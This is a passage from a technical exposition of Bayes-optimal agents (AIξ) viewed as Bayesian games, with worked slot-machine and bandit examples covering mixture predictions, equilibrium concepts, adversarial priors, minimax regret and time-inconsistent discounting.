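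Li and Veness and colleagues also bound the total error of these predictions. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is one of the candidates. In each cycle, sum the squared differences between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\xi$ assign to each possible percept. For any sequence of actions, the expected total over any number of cycles is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

For the slot machine, the limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the machine is A, the first pull of L uses up 0.125 of this, because the prediction is off by 0.25 for a win and 0.25 for a loss, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.125. All later pulls together can add at most the remaining 0.57, so the errors must shrink toward zero. For a candidate with a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is still only 13.8, so a low prior weight delays good predictions less than one might expect.

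### Two pulls on an unknown machine

Suppose the agent pulls twice and tries to win as often as possible. The second pull is the last, so the agent should choose the lever that is more likely to win. That lever is L if the agent's belief in A is above 3/7 (about 0.43) and R if it is below.

If it starts with L, it wins with probability 0.55. After a win it believes in A with probability 0.727 and pulls L again, which pays with probability 0.664. After a loss its belief in A is down to 0.222, and it switches to R, which pays with probability 0.556. The plan is worth

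$$0.55+0.55\times0.664+0.45\times0.556=1.165$$

The best plan that starts with R also stays after a win and switches after a loss, and it is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.06. So the agent starts with L.

An agent that could read a label on the machine would earn 1.6 on A by always pulling L and 1.2 on B by always pulling R. Its average would be 1.4, which is 0.235 more than it earns without the label. Most of the shortfall comes from B, where the agent without a label earns 0.81 instead of 1.2. On A it earns 1.52 instead of 1.6. Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the best value in a mixture is never more than the average of the best values in its components, because the agent has to use one policy for all the components.

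With two pulls there are eight policies, as in the lamp example. Four of them are not best under any prior. Here are the other four.

| Policy | Value on A | Value on B | Average at one half | Best if the prior on A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.100 | above 0.72 |
| L, then stay after a win, switch after a loss | 1.52 | 0.81 | 1.165 | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| R, then stay after a win, switch after a loss | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.060 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
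| Always R | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.000 | below 0.33 |

When the prior on A is between 0.36 and 0.43, the agent gives up some immediate reward to learn which machine it faces, which did not happen with the lamp. At a prior of 0.4, for example, R is more likely to pay on the first pull, with probability 0.52 against 0.50 for L. But the best plan starting with L is worth 1.094, while the best one starting with R is worth only 1.064. The agent gives up 0.02 in expected reward on the first pull because L distinguishes the two machines much better than R does, and it can use that information on the second pull. It does this without a separate preference for exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that it is a mistake to treat the Bayes-optimal policy as one that only exploits what it knows, since it explores whenever exploring raises its expected reward.

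### Why the equilibrium policy is the best policy in ξ

In equilibrium the agent's policy must have the highest *ex interim* value after each history. Li proves that this belief-weighted average equals the value of the same policy in the single environment $\xi$:

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$$

To see why, stop the interaction after cycle $m$ and write out the value in one environment, where $h$ has $n$ cycles:

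$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_{a_{n+1}x_{n+1}\ldots a_mx_m}U\;\Big[\prod_{i=n+1}^{m}\pi(a_i\mid h_{i-1})\Big]\;\nu(x_{n+1:m}\mid h\,a_{n+1:m})$$

$U$ is the discounted utility that the agent collects along the continuation. We multiply by $w(\nu\mid h)$ and sum over the candidates. Neither $U$ nor the product of action probabilities depends on $\nu$, so both can move outside this sum. The remaining sum, $\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(x_{n+1:m}\mid h\,a_{n+1:m})$, equals $\xi(x_{n+1:m}\mid h\,a_{n+1:m})$ by the argument for a single percept, applied to a string of percepts. The result is the value of $\pi$ in $\xi$.

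The equality also holds for endless interaction, in the limit $m \to \infty$. Utilities are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, so the part of the value after cycle $m$ shrinks to zero uniformly across environments.

The proof assumes that the policy can respond to $\nu$ only through the history and that utility depends only on the history. If utility also depended on nature's type, as the textbook definition allows, $U$ would vary with $\nu$ and could not be factored out of the sum. The agent would then need both $\xi$ and its beliefs about $\nu$ to choose.

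The equilibrium policy is therefore any policy that is optimal in $\xi$:

$$\pi^{\xi}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$$

The agent that follows it is AIξ, Hutter's Bayes-optimal agent. Hutter obtained this agent by replacing the unknown $\mu$ with $\xi$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines AIξ the same way, for a countable class of environments with a positive weight on each. If two actions tie, more than one policy is optimal, so AIξ is strictly speaking a set of policies.

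The agent has turned a problem about an unknown environment into one about a known environment, and it can solve that by working backward from the end:

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{x}\xi(x\mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_k\,u(hax)+V^{*}_{\xi}(hax)\big]$$

where $u$ is the utility of the cycle and $\gamma_k$ its discount weight. The calculation alternates between taking the best action and averaging over percepts, and the literature calls it expectimax. Its cost grows exponentially with the number of cycles. With two levers and two payouts there are four ways for each cycle to go, so ten pulls already have over a million histories. Veness and colleagues call this unacceptable for all but tiny horizons, and their program estimates the values by sampling possible futures instead. Updating the beliefs is cheap by comparison. For a finite class, it takes one multiplication per candidate in each cycle.

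Hutter shows that $\pi^\xi$ is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, because all the weights are positive, but $\pi^\xi$ already has the highest. Hutter also bounds how much another policy can gain. If it does worse than $\pi^\xi$ in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss times the prior weight of the environment where it loses, divided by the prior weight of the one where it gains. On the slot machine the weights are equal, so the gain can't exceed the loss. For instance, always pulling R gains 0.39 on B and loses 0.72 on A.

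Pareto optimality is a weak standard, though. Always pulling R also meets it, since no policy earns more than 1.2 on B. The policy recommended in $\Gamma_2$ is the one that suits the agent's prior, so a bad prior leads to a bad recommendation.

### Random machines as bundles of deterministic ones

In $\Gamma_1$ the environment is deterministic and all the uncertainty is in the agent's head. In $\Gamma_2$ an environment can be random even to someone who knows exactly which one it is. Li's equivalence theorem connects the two games. Take a prior $w$ over a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of deterministic programs, and define a measure $\mu$ by adding up the weights of all the programs that would answer the actions with the given percepts:

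$$\mu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{Q}}w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

In the perfect Bayesian equilibrium of $\Gamma_1$, the agent with the prior $w$ over programs then chooses the same actions as an agent in $\Gamma_2$ that knows the environment is $\mu$.

The proof first groups the programs by the percepts they would produce, so that the weight of each group becomes a probability under $\mu$. The only remaining difference is that the agent in $\Gamma_1$ compares complete policies, while the agent in $\Gamma_2$ works backward one cycle at a time. A policy's action after one string of percepts can be chosen independently of its action after another, so the best complete policy takes the best action at every point, and the two methods agree.

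In this way, the lamp box becomes a single random box. Its R button lights the lamp with probability 0.4 on the first press and never fails once it has worked. Someone who knew exactly how this random box behaves would choose the same plan as the uncertain agent in $\Gamma_1$.

The translation also works in the other direction, by fixing the random results in advance. Two pulls on the slot machine have four hidden results, one for each lever on each pull, which makes sixteen possible programs. The program in which all four results are wins has weight 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.1024 if the machine is A and 0.0324 if it is B. With a prior of one half on each machine, these average to 0.0674. Doing this for all sixteen programs gives a prior for $\Gamma_1$. The equilibrium is again to pull L first, then stay after a win and switch after a loss, with an expected value of 1.165. Li uses the same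 averaging to argue that a prior over priors, or any higher level, is unnecessary, since each level can be averaged into the one below.

If play never ends, an exact translation in this direction needs uncountably many programs. A countable class of programs with positive weights gives some infinite sequence of payouts a positive probability, but machine A gives every such sequence probability zero.

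The version with sixteen programs does not include "machine A" as a candidate, so the agent cannot assign it a belief of 0.727. The agent's choices are still the same because they depend only on $\xi$. An agent unsure which of two memoryless machines it faces makes the same pulls as one certain that it faces a single machine with the memory built into $\xi$. An observer who saw only the pulls could not tell which of these beliefs the agent held, or whether it took itself to be learning.

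### *Ex ante*, *ex interim* and *ex post*

A player in a Bayesian game can compute its expected utility at three points. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook that Li cites, define them by who knows what:

- *ex ante*, the player does not know anyone's type, including its own;
- *ex interim*, it knows its own type but not the others';
- *ex post*, the calculation uses everyone's actual type.

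The lecture notes *bayesian games*, from Brown University, treat these as three phases of the game.

It makes little difference whether a player plans *ex ante* or *ex interim*. According to Shoham and Leyton-Brown, what a player would do as one type doesn't affect its payoff as another, so the best plan made in advance consists of the best action for each type. An agent with only one type gains no information from learning its type, so its *ex ante* and *ex interim* values are equal before the first pull. On the slot machine, both are 1.165.

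The *ex ante* and *ex interim* values differ once play has begun, because Li's *ex interim* value also takes in the history so far. A complete strategy for two pulls includes what the agent would do after starting with R, even if it plans to start with L. This part of the strategy doesn't affect the *ex ante* value, so all four ways of filling it in give *ex ante* optimal strategies. Only one of the four is also *ex interim* optimal after every history, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires it. That strategy pulls R again after a win on R and L after a loss.

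Li's summary table puts AIξ and the agent of $\Gamma_1$ in a row headed "Ex Ante Equilibrium", which looks like a slip. In the definitions of both agents, Li marks the averaged value "Ex Interim" and the resulting policy "Perfect Bayesian", and in the proof he computes the average with the belief at $h$. An ex ante equilibrium would allow the agent to play badly after pulling the wrong lever by mistake.

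Li uses *ex post* differently from Shoham and Leyton-Brown. For Li, a policy is *ex post* optimal if it is best in the true environment, so "always L" is *ex post* optimal on A and "always R" on B. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use "*ex post* equilibrium" for strategies that remain best replies whatever the players' types turn out to be. No player would want to change its strategy after learning all the types, so the prior does not matter. The slot machine has no such equilibrium because no policy is best on both A and B, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that in general one may not exist.

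Li's version is easier to satisfy. One of Li's theorems shows that every environment measure has an optimal policy if the remaining utility approaches zero as play goes on. Under this condition AIξ exists, because $\xi$ is itself an environment measure. AIξ is *ex post* optimal in $\xi$, though $\xi$ is usually not the true environment.

### Too many types, and a type that chooses itself

Li first sets up $\Gamma_2$ with the set of all environment measures, which is too large for a prior to give every member a positive weight. At most ten members can have a weight of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive weight. Everything derived above therefore assumes the countable class that Li uses to define $\xi$.

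One could also keep an uncountable class and spread the prior over it as a density. For example, the class could consist of machines with a single lever that differ only in the probability $\theta$ that it pays, with a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1. After one win the density becomes $2\theta$, and the probability of another win is 2/3. Bayes' rule still works, with integrals in place of sums, because a win has positive probability even though each single value of $\theta$ has probability zero.

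*Perfect Regular Equilibrium* (Jung, 2010) shows that this can go badly wrong in other games. In its example, a sender has a type anywhere between 0 and 1 and reports it truthfully to a receiver, who wants to match it. The receiver believes that every report is too high by a fixed amount and corrects for it. This belief is wrong almost every time, but it doesn't violate Bayes' rule, which never applies because each particular report has probability zero. Together with this belief, the two players' strategies even form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium under the obvious extension of the definition, although the receiver could do better by taking the reports at face value. To fix this, Jung replaces Bayes' rule with a more general form of conditional probability, which requires beliefs to be correct on average over sets of reports.

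The problem in that example arises because both the moves and the types form a continuum. In $\Gamma_2$ the percepts come from a finite set, so there are only countably many finite histories. The histories to which $\xi$ gives probability zero therefore have total probability zero, and an agent whose beliefs match the opening lottery will, with probability one, never meet any of them. However, the short proof of Pareto optimality no longer works with a density. A rival policy could do better in one environment and equally well in all the others without raising the average, because a single environment has no weight.

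The agent's side of $\Gamma_2$ needs a repair too. Li gives the agent the same set of types as nature, which can't be quite right, since nature's types emit percepts and the agent has to choose actions. Li presumably means the set of policies, but then chance draws a policy for the agent, which is supposed to choose its own. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's terms, a player learns its own type and chooses only its strategy, which specifies what to do given that type.

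As in $\Gamma_1$, the remedy is to give the agent a single type and make policies its strategies. Then $\pi^\xi$ and $w(\cdot\mid h)$, with nature following its type, meet the four conditions. The belief starts at the prior, the agent's actions do not change it, and percepts update it by Bayes' rule. Sequential rationality for the agent follows from the mixture theorem, since a policy that is best in $\xi$ from $h$ onward is also best against the belief at $h$. This covers every history to which $\xi$ gives positive probability.

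### Histories that no candidate allows

A history can have probability zero because the agent's policy avoids it. An agent that always starts with L never sees a first win on R, but it can still compute what it would believe after one. The update formula takes the actions as given and adjusts the belief only for how likely the percepts were, so the belief in A would be 0.4. In the hiring game, by contrast, the employer could believe anything about a worker who chose an unexpected amount of education.

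If no candidate allows the percepts, Bayes' rule cannot be applied. Suppose the R lever is broken and never pays on either candidate machine, but one day it pays. The denominator in Bayes' rule and the probability that $\xi$ gives to the history are then both zero, so $\xi$ gives no predictions from here on and "the best policy in $\xi$" is undefined. Sequential rationality still requires the agent to do what is best. The agent may adopt any new belief about the candidates, say 0.9 in A, and carry on from there.

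For this to work, machine A must still assign probabilities after an event to which it gave probability zero. Li gives two definitions of an environment and treats them as equivalent. The first gives the probabilities of whole strings of percepts, from which the probability of the next percept follows by division, but the division fails if the string so far has probability zero. The second gives the probability of the next percept after every history, including impossible ones. It contains more information, such as that L on machine A still pays with probability 0.8 after R has produced an outcome that had probability zero. The game needs the second definition, as does any account that requires a best policy after every history. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) requires this when it defines optimal policies.

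Equilibrium therefore determines the agent's action, up to ties, only after histories to which $\xi$ assigns positive probability. After other histories, there can be many equilibria, one for each belief the agent might adopt. This matters mainly when the true environment is not among the candidates, because the agent may then act on an arbitrary belief for the rest of its life.

A designer can prevent this by adding a candidate that allows everything, such as a machine that pays half the time on either lever, with a weight of 0.001. Then $\xi$ gives every finite history a positive probability. But when the broken lever pays, the weights of A and B drop to zero and stay there. The new candidate gets all the weight, and the agent becomes indifferent between the levers. The agent does better if the designer instead gives R the same small chance of paying, such as 0.01, on both machines. A payout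 from R then leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and the agent can go on learning from L.

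## Changing the payoffs: a hostile nature and an agent whose preferences shift

The slot machines A and B paid out at the rates in their table because nature followed its type. Equilibrium allows nature to do this but doesn't require it. In $\Gamma_2$, Li gives nature a payoff of 1 for any history that its type could have produced, and machine A can produce a win or a loss on either lever. Nature of type A therefore earns 1 whatever it emits, even if it pays out on half of all pulls or on none.

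Some of these other strategies lead to strange equilibria. Suppose nature never pays, whichever type it has. Then a loss is not evidence about the type, so the agent's belief in A stays at one half and neither lever is better. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the agent earns 0 from two pulls instead of 1.165. In another equilibrium, A pays at B's rates and B pays at A's. The agent earns 1.165 again but takes a win on L as evidence for B.

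$\Gamma_1$ does not have this gap, because a deterministic program allows only one percept after each action and nature loses its payoff if it emits any other.

No other payoff that depends only on nature's type and the history would close the gap in $\Gamma_2$. Nature's expected payoff from a random move is a weighted average of its payoffs from the percepts it might emit. If paying out on 80 percent of pulls is optimal for nature, it must value a win and a loss equally, so paying out on 50 percent is just as good.

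The simplest fix is to require nature of each type $\nu$ to follow its assigned strategy, so that it emits $x$ with probability $\nu(x\mid ha)$ by definition. Sequential rationality then constrains only the agent. Alternatively, one can remove nature as a player and treat its moves as chance moves. Either way, the agent has the same beliefs and the same best policies, and everything derived for $\Gamma_2$ holds again.

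Calling nature a player is then useful only because it lets us give nature a different payoff. *Playing against Nature* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2018) calls Nature a player, but one that is indifferent among outcomes and draws its moves from a causal model. In the paper's test case, Nature gives a patient one of two diseases, a doctor chooses between a pill and surgery without knowing which disease it is, and Nature draws the result. The agent in the doctor's role knew which variables affect which, but not the probabilities. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm and also learned the causal model. The paper leaves the case where Nature has goals to future work.

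### A prior chosen to make prediction hard

We can give nature the goal of harming the agent. If a hostile nature controlled every percept, it would never give the agent any reward. The game is less one-sided if nature only chooses the prior $w$. Chance then draws an environment from $w$, and that environment generates percepts according to its own probabilities.

李's 2020 article sketches a game of this kind in which the agent only predicts. Since the article is about Leibniz, the hostile player is God, who chooses a distribution over possible worlds to maximise the average redundancy of the agent's predictions. The agent answers with a Bayesian mixture of those worlds, trying to minimise that redundancy. 李 proposes the resulting prior as a candidate for general-purpose learning and describes the attitude behind it as planning for the worst while making the greatest effort.

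Redundancy measures the cost of a wrong prediction in bits. Suppose the agent gives each possible string of percepts $x$ a probability $q(x)$. An ideal code based on $q$ uses about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits for $x$, so likely strings get short codewords. If the true environment is $\nu$, a code based on $\nu$ would have been shorter on average, and the redundancy is the difference:

$$D(\nu\,\|\,q)=\sum_x\nu(x)\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{q(x)}$$

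The redundancy is zero only if $q$ and $\nu$ agree. For a given prior, the agent's best response is the mixture $\xi_w$, because any other $q$ has a higher average redundancy, by exactly $D(\xi_w\,\|\,q)$. The average redundancy of $\xi_w$ is the information that the percepts carry about which environment produced them. Its maximum over all priors is called the channel capacity, where the environment is the channel's input and the percepts are its output. The agent can't lower this capacity, although 李's wording suggests that it can. It can only keep its redundancy from exceeding the capacity.

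The redundancy-capacity theorem states that the agent can do exactly that:

$$\min_q\max_{\nu}D(\nu\,\|\,q)=\max_w\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,D(\nu\,\|\,\xi_w)$$

On the left, the agent commits to a prediction and nature then picks the worst environment for it. On the right, nature commits to a prior and the agent then picks the best prediction. The two sides are equal, so moving first is not a disadvantage here, though it usually is. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the result to Gallager and Ryabko and describes their common value as a kind of radius. The best prediction lies at the centre of the candidates, and no candidate is farther from it than the capacity. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) derives the result as a special case of a theorem about zero-sum games between a decision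 maker and nature.

For example, nature might choose one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and toss it once. The worst prior gives each coin probability one half, so the agent predicts heads with probability 0.5. Its redundancy is then 0.531 bits whichever coin it faces, which is the value of the game. If nature put 0.8 on the first coin instead, the agent would predict heads with probability 0.74 and its average redundancy would drop to 0.358 bits. But an agent that always predicted heads with probability 0.74 would risk a redundancy of 1.32 bits on the second coin.

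With more tosses, the agent starts to recognise the coin. The value rises to 0.742 bits for two tosses, 0.862 for three and 0.922 for four, but it never exceeds 1 bit, because one bit is enough to identify one of two coins. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) states the theorem per prediction, dividing the capacity by the number of observations. The value per toss falls from 0.531 bits for one toss to 0.23 bits for four.

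A worst prior can give some candidates no weight. Grünwald and Dawid show that it puts all its weight on environments where the agent's redundancy equals the value of the game. Suppose we add a fair coin to the other two. For a single toss, the prediction of 0.5 is exactly right for the fair coin, so nature gains nothing by choosing that coin and gives it no weight. Over four tosses, an agent that had ruled out the fair coin would have a redundancy of 1.19 bits on it, because it would keep mistaking chance runs for bias, so nature must give the fair coin some weight. The worst prior therefore depends on how long the game lasts, and it can violate Li's requirement that every candidate in $\xi$ have a positive weight.

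### Playing for rewards against a hostile prior

An agent that acts usually cares more about rewards than about bits. Suppose a hostile nature chooses the probability $w$ of machine A, and the agent pulls a lever once. L wins with probability $0.3+0.5w$ and R with probability $0.6-0.2w$. Nature minimizes the larger of these probabilities by making them equal, at $w=3/7$, where both levers win with probability 0.514.

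Both levers are best replies at that belief, so a Bayesian agent could always pull R. But if nature expected this, it would always supply machine A, and the agent would win only 40 percent of the time. To prevent this, the agent pulls L with probability 2/7 and R with probability 5/7. It then wins with probability 0.514 on either machine, so nature cannot gain by changing its prior. In $\Gamma_2$ nature could not respond to the agent's policy, so the agent never needed to randomise.

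With two pulls, the worst prior on A falls from 0.43 to 0.36. The value is 1.066, more than twice the one-pull value of 0.514, because the agent can learn from the first pull. The agent starts with L about 5 percent of the time and with R otherwise. Either way, it stays after a win and switches after a loss.

Nature picks the prior only once, so the agent keeps updating by Bayes' rule. If it starts with R and wins, its belief in A falls from 0.36 to 0.27, and it pulls R again. An agent that recomputed the worst prior before the second pull would set its belief to 3/7 and discard what it learned from the first.

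*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies this game for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) had considered it earlier as a way for a Bayesian agent to choose a prior when it has no basis for one. In both papers, nature chooses the prior without seeing the agent's policy. If nature saw the policy first, it would not need a prior and could pick the worst environment for that policy.

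Reward is a poor measure for such a game. If one of the candidates is a broken machine that never pays, a hostile nature always supplies that machine, the agent earns 0, and every policy is equally good. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned if it had known the environment. On the broken machine the regret is zero whatever the agent does, so nature gains nothing by supplying it. For one pull on A or B, the worst prior is still 3/7, but the agent now pulls L with probability 4/7 instead of 2/7. Its expected regret is then 0.171 on either machine.

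They prove that the game has a value, for both reward and regret, if there are finitely many candidate environments, states and actions and play ends at a fixed time. This means that an agent that commits to a policy first can guarantee as good a result as it could get if it knew nature's prior before choosing. As in the slot machine example, it may have to randomise to do so. They leave open whether a value exists for uncountable families of environments.

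The game no longer has a value if regret is measured against an agent that knows only the prior. An agent that replies to a known prior has no regret, because it plays the best policy for that prior. But if the agent commits first and two of the environments have no optimal policy in common, nature can choose a prior that gives it positive regret.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also computed worst priors in three experiments:

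- For two levers with unknown winning rates and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior treated both levers alike and was nearly uniform, with slightly more weight on rates close to 0 and 1.
- In sets of 16 randomly generated environments with five steps of play, the minimax policy had a clearly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior.
- In an infinite class of environments with five states and 1,000 steps, they could only approximate the solution. The resulting policy was the most robust of three across six test priors, but without any guarantee that it would remain so on others.

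The second result is partly true by design, since the minimax policy is chosen to minimize worst-case regret. Protecting against a hostile nature also lowers the agent's reward when nature isn't hostile. If A and B are equally likely, an agent that always pulls L wins 55 percent of single pulls, while the agent that protects its reward with the 2/7 mix wins 51.4 percent.

### Plans that the agent later drops

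The agent's payoff can change too, even during play. In Li's formulas, the agent at time $t$ weights the utility of cycle $k$ by a discount $d(t,k)$, so the same reward can count for more or less depending on when the agent considers it.

Suppose the agent can take a reward of 10 at time 2 or wait for 15 at time 3. It gives a reward in the current cycle its full weight and every future reward a weight of 0.6. At time 1 both rewards are in the future and are worth 6 and 9, so the agent plans to wait. At time 2 the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one is still worth 9, so the agent takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new.

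People reverse their preferences in a similar way. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites an experiment in which many people preferred 50 dollars in three years and three weeks to 20 dollars in three years, but preferred 20 dollars now to 50 dollars in three weeks.

An agent can also put off exploration it had planned. With two pulls on the slot machine and a prior of 0.4 on A, an agent that counts both pulls equally starts with L, giving up a little on the first pull to learn more. If the agent instead weights all future rewards by 0.3, it still plans to start with L one cycle before the first pull, because both pulls are then in the future and count equally. At the first pull, only the second is discounted. Starting with L is then worth 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.594 = 0.678 and starting with R is worth 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.544 = 0.683, so the agent pulls R.

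Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition under which an agent never has a reason to drop its plan, whatever the environment. For every time $t$ there must be a positive number $\alpha_t$ such that

$$d(t,k)=\alpha_t\,d(1,k)\qquad\text{for all }k\ge t$$

The agent may care less about everything as time passes, but the relative weights of the remaining cycles must stay the same. In the example, cycle 3 counts as much as cycle 2 when the agent looks ahead from time 1, but only 0.6 times as much at time 2. The agent's preference therefore reverses whenever the cycle 2 reward is between 0.6 and 1 times the cycle 3 reward, as it is here (10/15 is about 0.67). The proof uses the same idea to show that if the relative weights of two cycles change between two times, the agent will rank some pair of rewards differently at those times.

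The weights $\gamma_k$ in the formula for $\Gamma_2$ pass this test because they depend only on the cycle in which the utility arrives. If the weights instead depend only on the delay, they pass only if each is the same fraction of the one before, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. This is called geometric discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe how people value future rewards, fails the test.

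### A game among successive selves

If the agent's weights are inconsistent, an equilibrium may not exist when we treat the agent as one player and judge its policy after each history by the weights it has at that time. In the example with 10 and 15, sequential rationality requires a policy that waits at time 1, but at time 2 it requires one that doesn't. No policy meets both requirements, so the example has no equilibrium.

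Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by splitting the agent into many players, one for each cycle. The player for cycle $t$ chooses only the action in that cycle and values the whole stream of rewards by its own weights. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the player due to move can't gain by changing its own action while all the others keep to the policy. In the example, the player at time 2 takes the 10, and the player at time 1 can't prevent it. The player at time 1 would give up to 3 units of its own reward to remove the smaller reward, since it values waiting at 9 and the actual outcome at only 6. An agent with consistent weights would never give up reward to remove one of its own options.

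They prove that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of the distant future shrinks to zero. To prove this, they cut the game off after some number of cycles, solve the shortened game backward from its last cycle, and repeat with later and later cut-offs. Some of the resulting policies agree on ever longer stretches of play, and the policy they converge to is an equilibrium of the endless game.

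The theorem assumes a known environment, but we can use the mixture $\xi$ as that environment. All the selves see the same history and update the same prior, so they disagree only about how to weight rewards. Lattimore and Hutter assume for convenience that the history and action determine each reward. A random payout fits their setting if we count it as an observation and use its expected value as the reward.

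The equilibrium need not be unique. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at time 1, 2/3 at time 2, 3/4 at time 3 and so on, and counts only the current cycle and the next one. The current self prefers to wait if the next self will collect the larger reward, and otherwise prefers to collect now. In one equilibrium the selves at odd times collect and the agent gets 1/2, while in another the selves at even times collect and it gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter have no general rule for choosing between such equilibria and count this as a reason to give agents consistent weights.

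Computing an equilibrium can also be hard. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study agents that discount geometrically in every cycle, but with a factor that changes over time. If the factor converges to a value outside a finite set of exceptions, they can construct an equilibrium in which all selves from some time on use the same policy, and then work backward to find the earlier selves' actions. But deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, even if the factor stays constant until a known date and then drops to zero. The paper also gives a method for computing approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount by deviating. The method's running time depends on how quickly the discount factor converges.

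### When Li's step-by-step agent is in equilibrium

Li's agent replans in every cycle using that cycle's weights, and Li calls the resulting policy "Perfect Bayesian". Lattimore and Hutter study the same policy under the name "mixed policy", although it involves no randomising. They show that if the weights are time-consistent, this policy has the same value as the best plan made at the start and as every subgame perfect equilibrium. Li's label is correct in that case, and Li notes that the replanning policy equals the one chosen in a single cycle only under time consistency.

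With inconsistent weights, the step-by-step agent mistakenly acts as though its later selves will carry out its current plan. The mistake does no harm if it doesn't affect what the agent does now. In the choice between 10 and 15, for example, the agent has no real decision to make at time 1, and its policy of taking the 10 at time 2 is an equilibrium among the selves.

Now add a reward of 7 that the agent can take at time 1 instead of going on. The step-by-step agent turns it down, because at time 1 its plan to wait for the 15 is worth 9. But at time 2 it takes the 10, which was worth only 6 at time 1. The first self would have done better to take the 7, so the policy is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of this game, the first self foresees what the second self will do and takes the 7.

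The loss can be much larger. When faced with the growing reward, the agent that counts only two cycles always plans to collect in the next cycle, so it never collects and earns nothing. But Lattimore and Hutter show that the first self's loss is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each cycle to the next, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a consistent set of weights, do little damage.

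In one of Li's examples, a reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards of the next $m_t$ cycles, where the horizon $m_t$ may vary with time. Whether the agent's policy is an equilibrium depends on $m_t$. If $m_t$ shrinks by one in each cycle, the final date is fixed and the policy is an equilibrium. If $m_t$ is always 2, this is the agent that waits forever.

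## The untried lever: an equilibrium built on a false belief

An agent can update correctly, plan consistently and face an indifferent nature, and still choose the worse of two options in every round. Suppose the agent has two levers. It knows that one gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. It has never pulled the other, and knows only that it gives 1 in every round (the good case) or 0 in every round (the bad case). The agent discounts geometrically, so each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Statisticians call this a bandit problem.

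### When a try is worth the cost

Let $w$ be the agent's belief in the good case. If the agent always pulls the known lever, it earns

$$0.5\,(1+0.9+0.81+\ldots)=\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5$$

A single pull of the untried lever reveals which case it is. In the good case the agent keeps pulling it and earns 10. In the bad case it earns nothing in that round and then goes back to the known lever, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Trying is therefore better than never trying if

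$$10\,w+4.5\,(1-w)>5,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad w>\tfrac{1}{11}\approx0.091$$

The agent gains nothing by delaying the trial. Pulling the known lever provides no information about the untried one, so the agent would face the same choice with the same belief in the next round. The value of a delayed trial is a weighted average of the value of trying now and the value of never trying, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

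An agent that cared only about the current round would need a belief above 0.5 to try the lever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.01 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.001 for $\gamma=0.999$. The threshold is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1, so some positive beliefs are too low to make even a very patient agent try the lever.

Now suppose the belief is 0.05. Trying the other lever is worth 4.775, which is less than 5, so the agent pulls the known lever. It receives 0.5, as it would whether the untried lever is good or bad, so its belief stays at 0.05 and it makes the same choice in every later round. If the untried lever is good, the agent earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

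No percept ever contradicts the agent's beliefs, because the mixture $\xi$ assigns probability 1 to a payout of 0.5 from the known lever, and the agent always receives 0.5. Its total prediction error is therefore zero, while the bound from $\Gamma_2$ allows up to $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. The agent still gets only half of the available reward.

### Why this is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Nature has two types here, good and bad. Both are deterministic, so this is a case of $\Gamma_1$. Let the agent pull the untried lever whenever its current belief in the good type is above 1/11, and the known lever otherwise.

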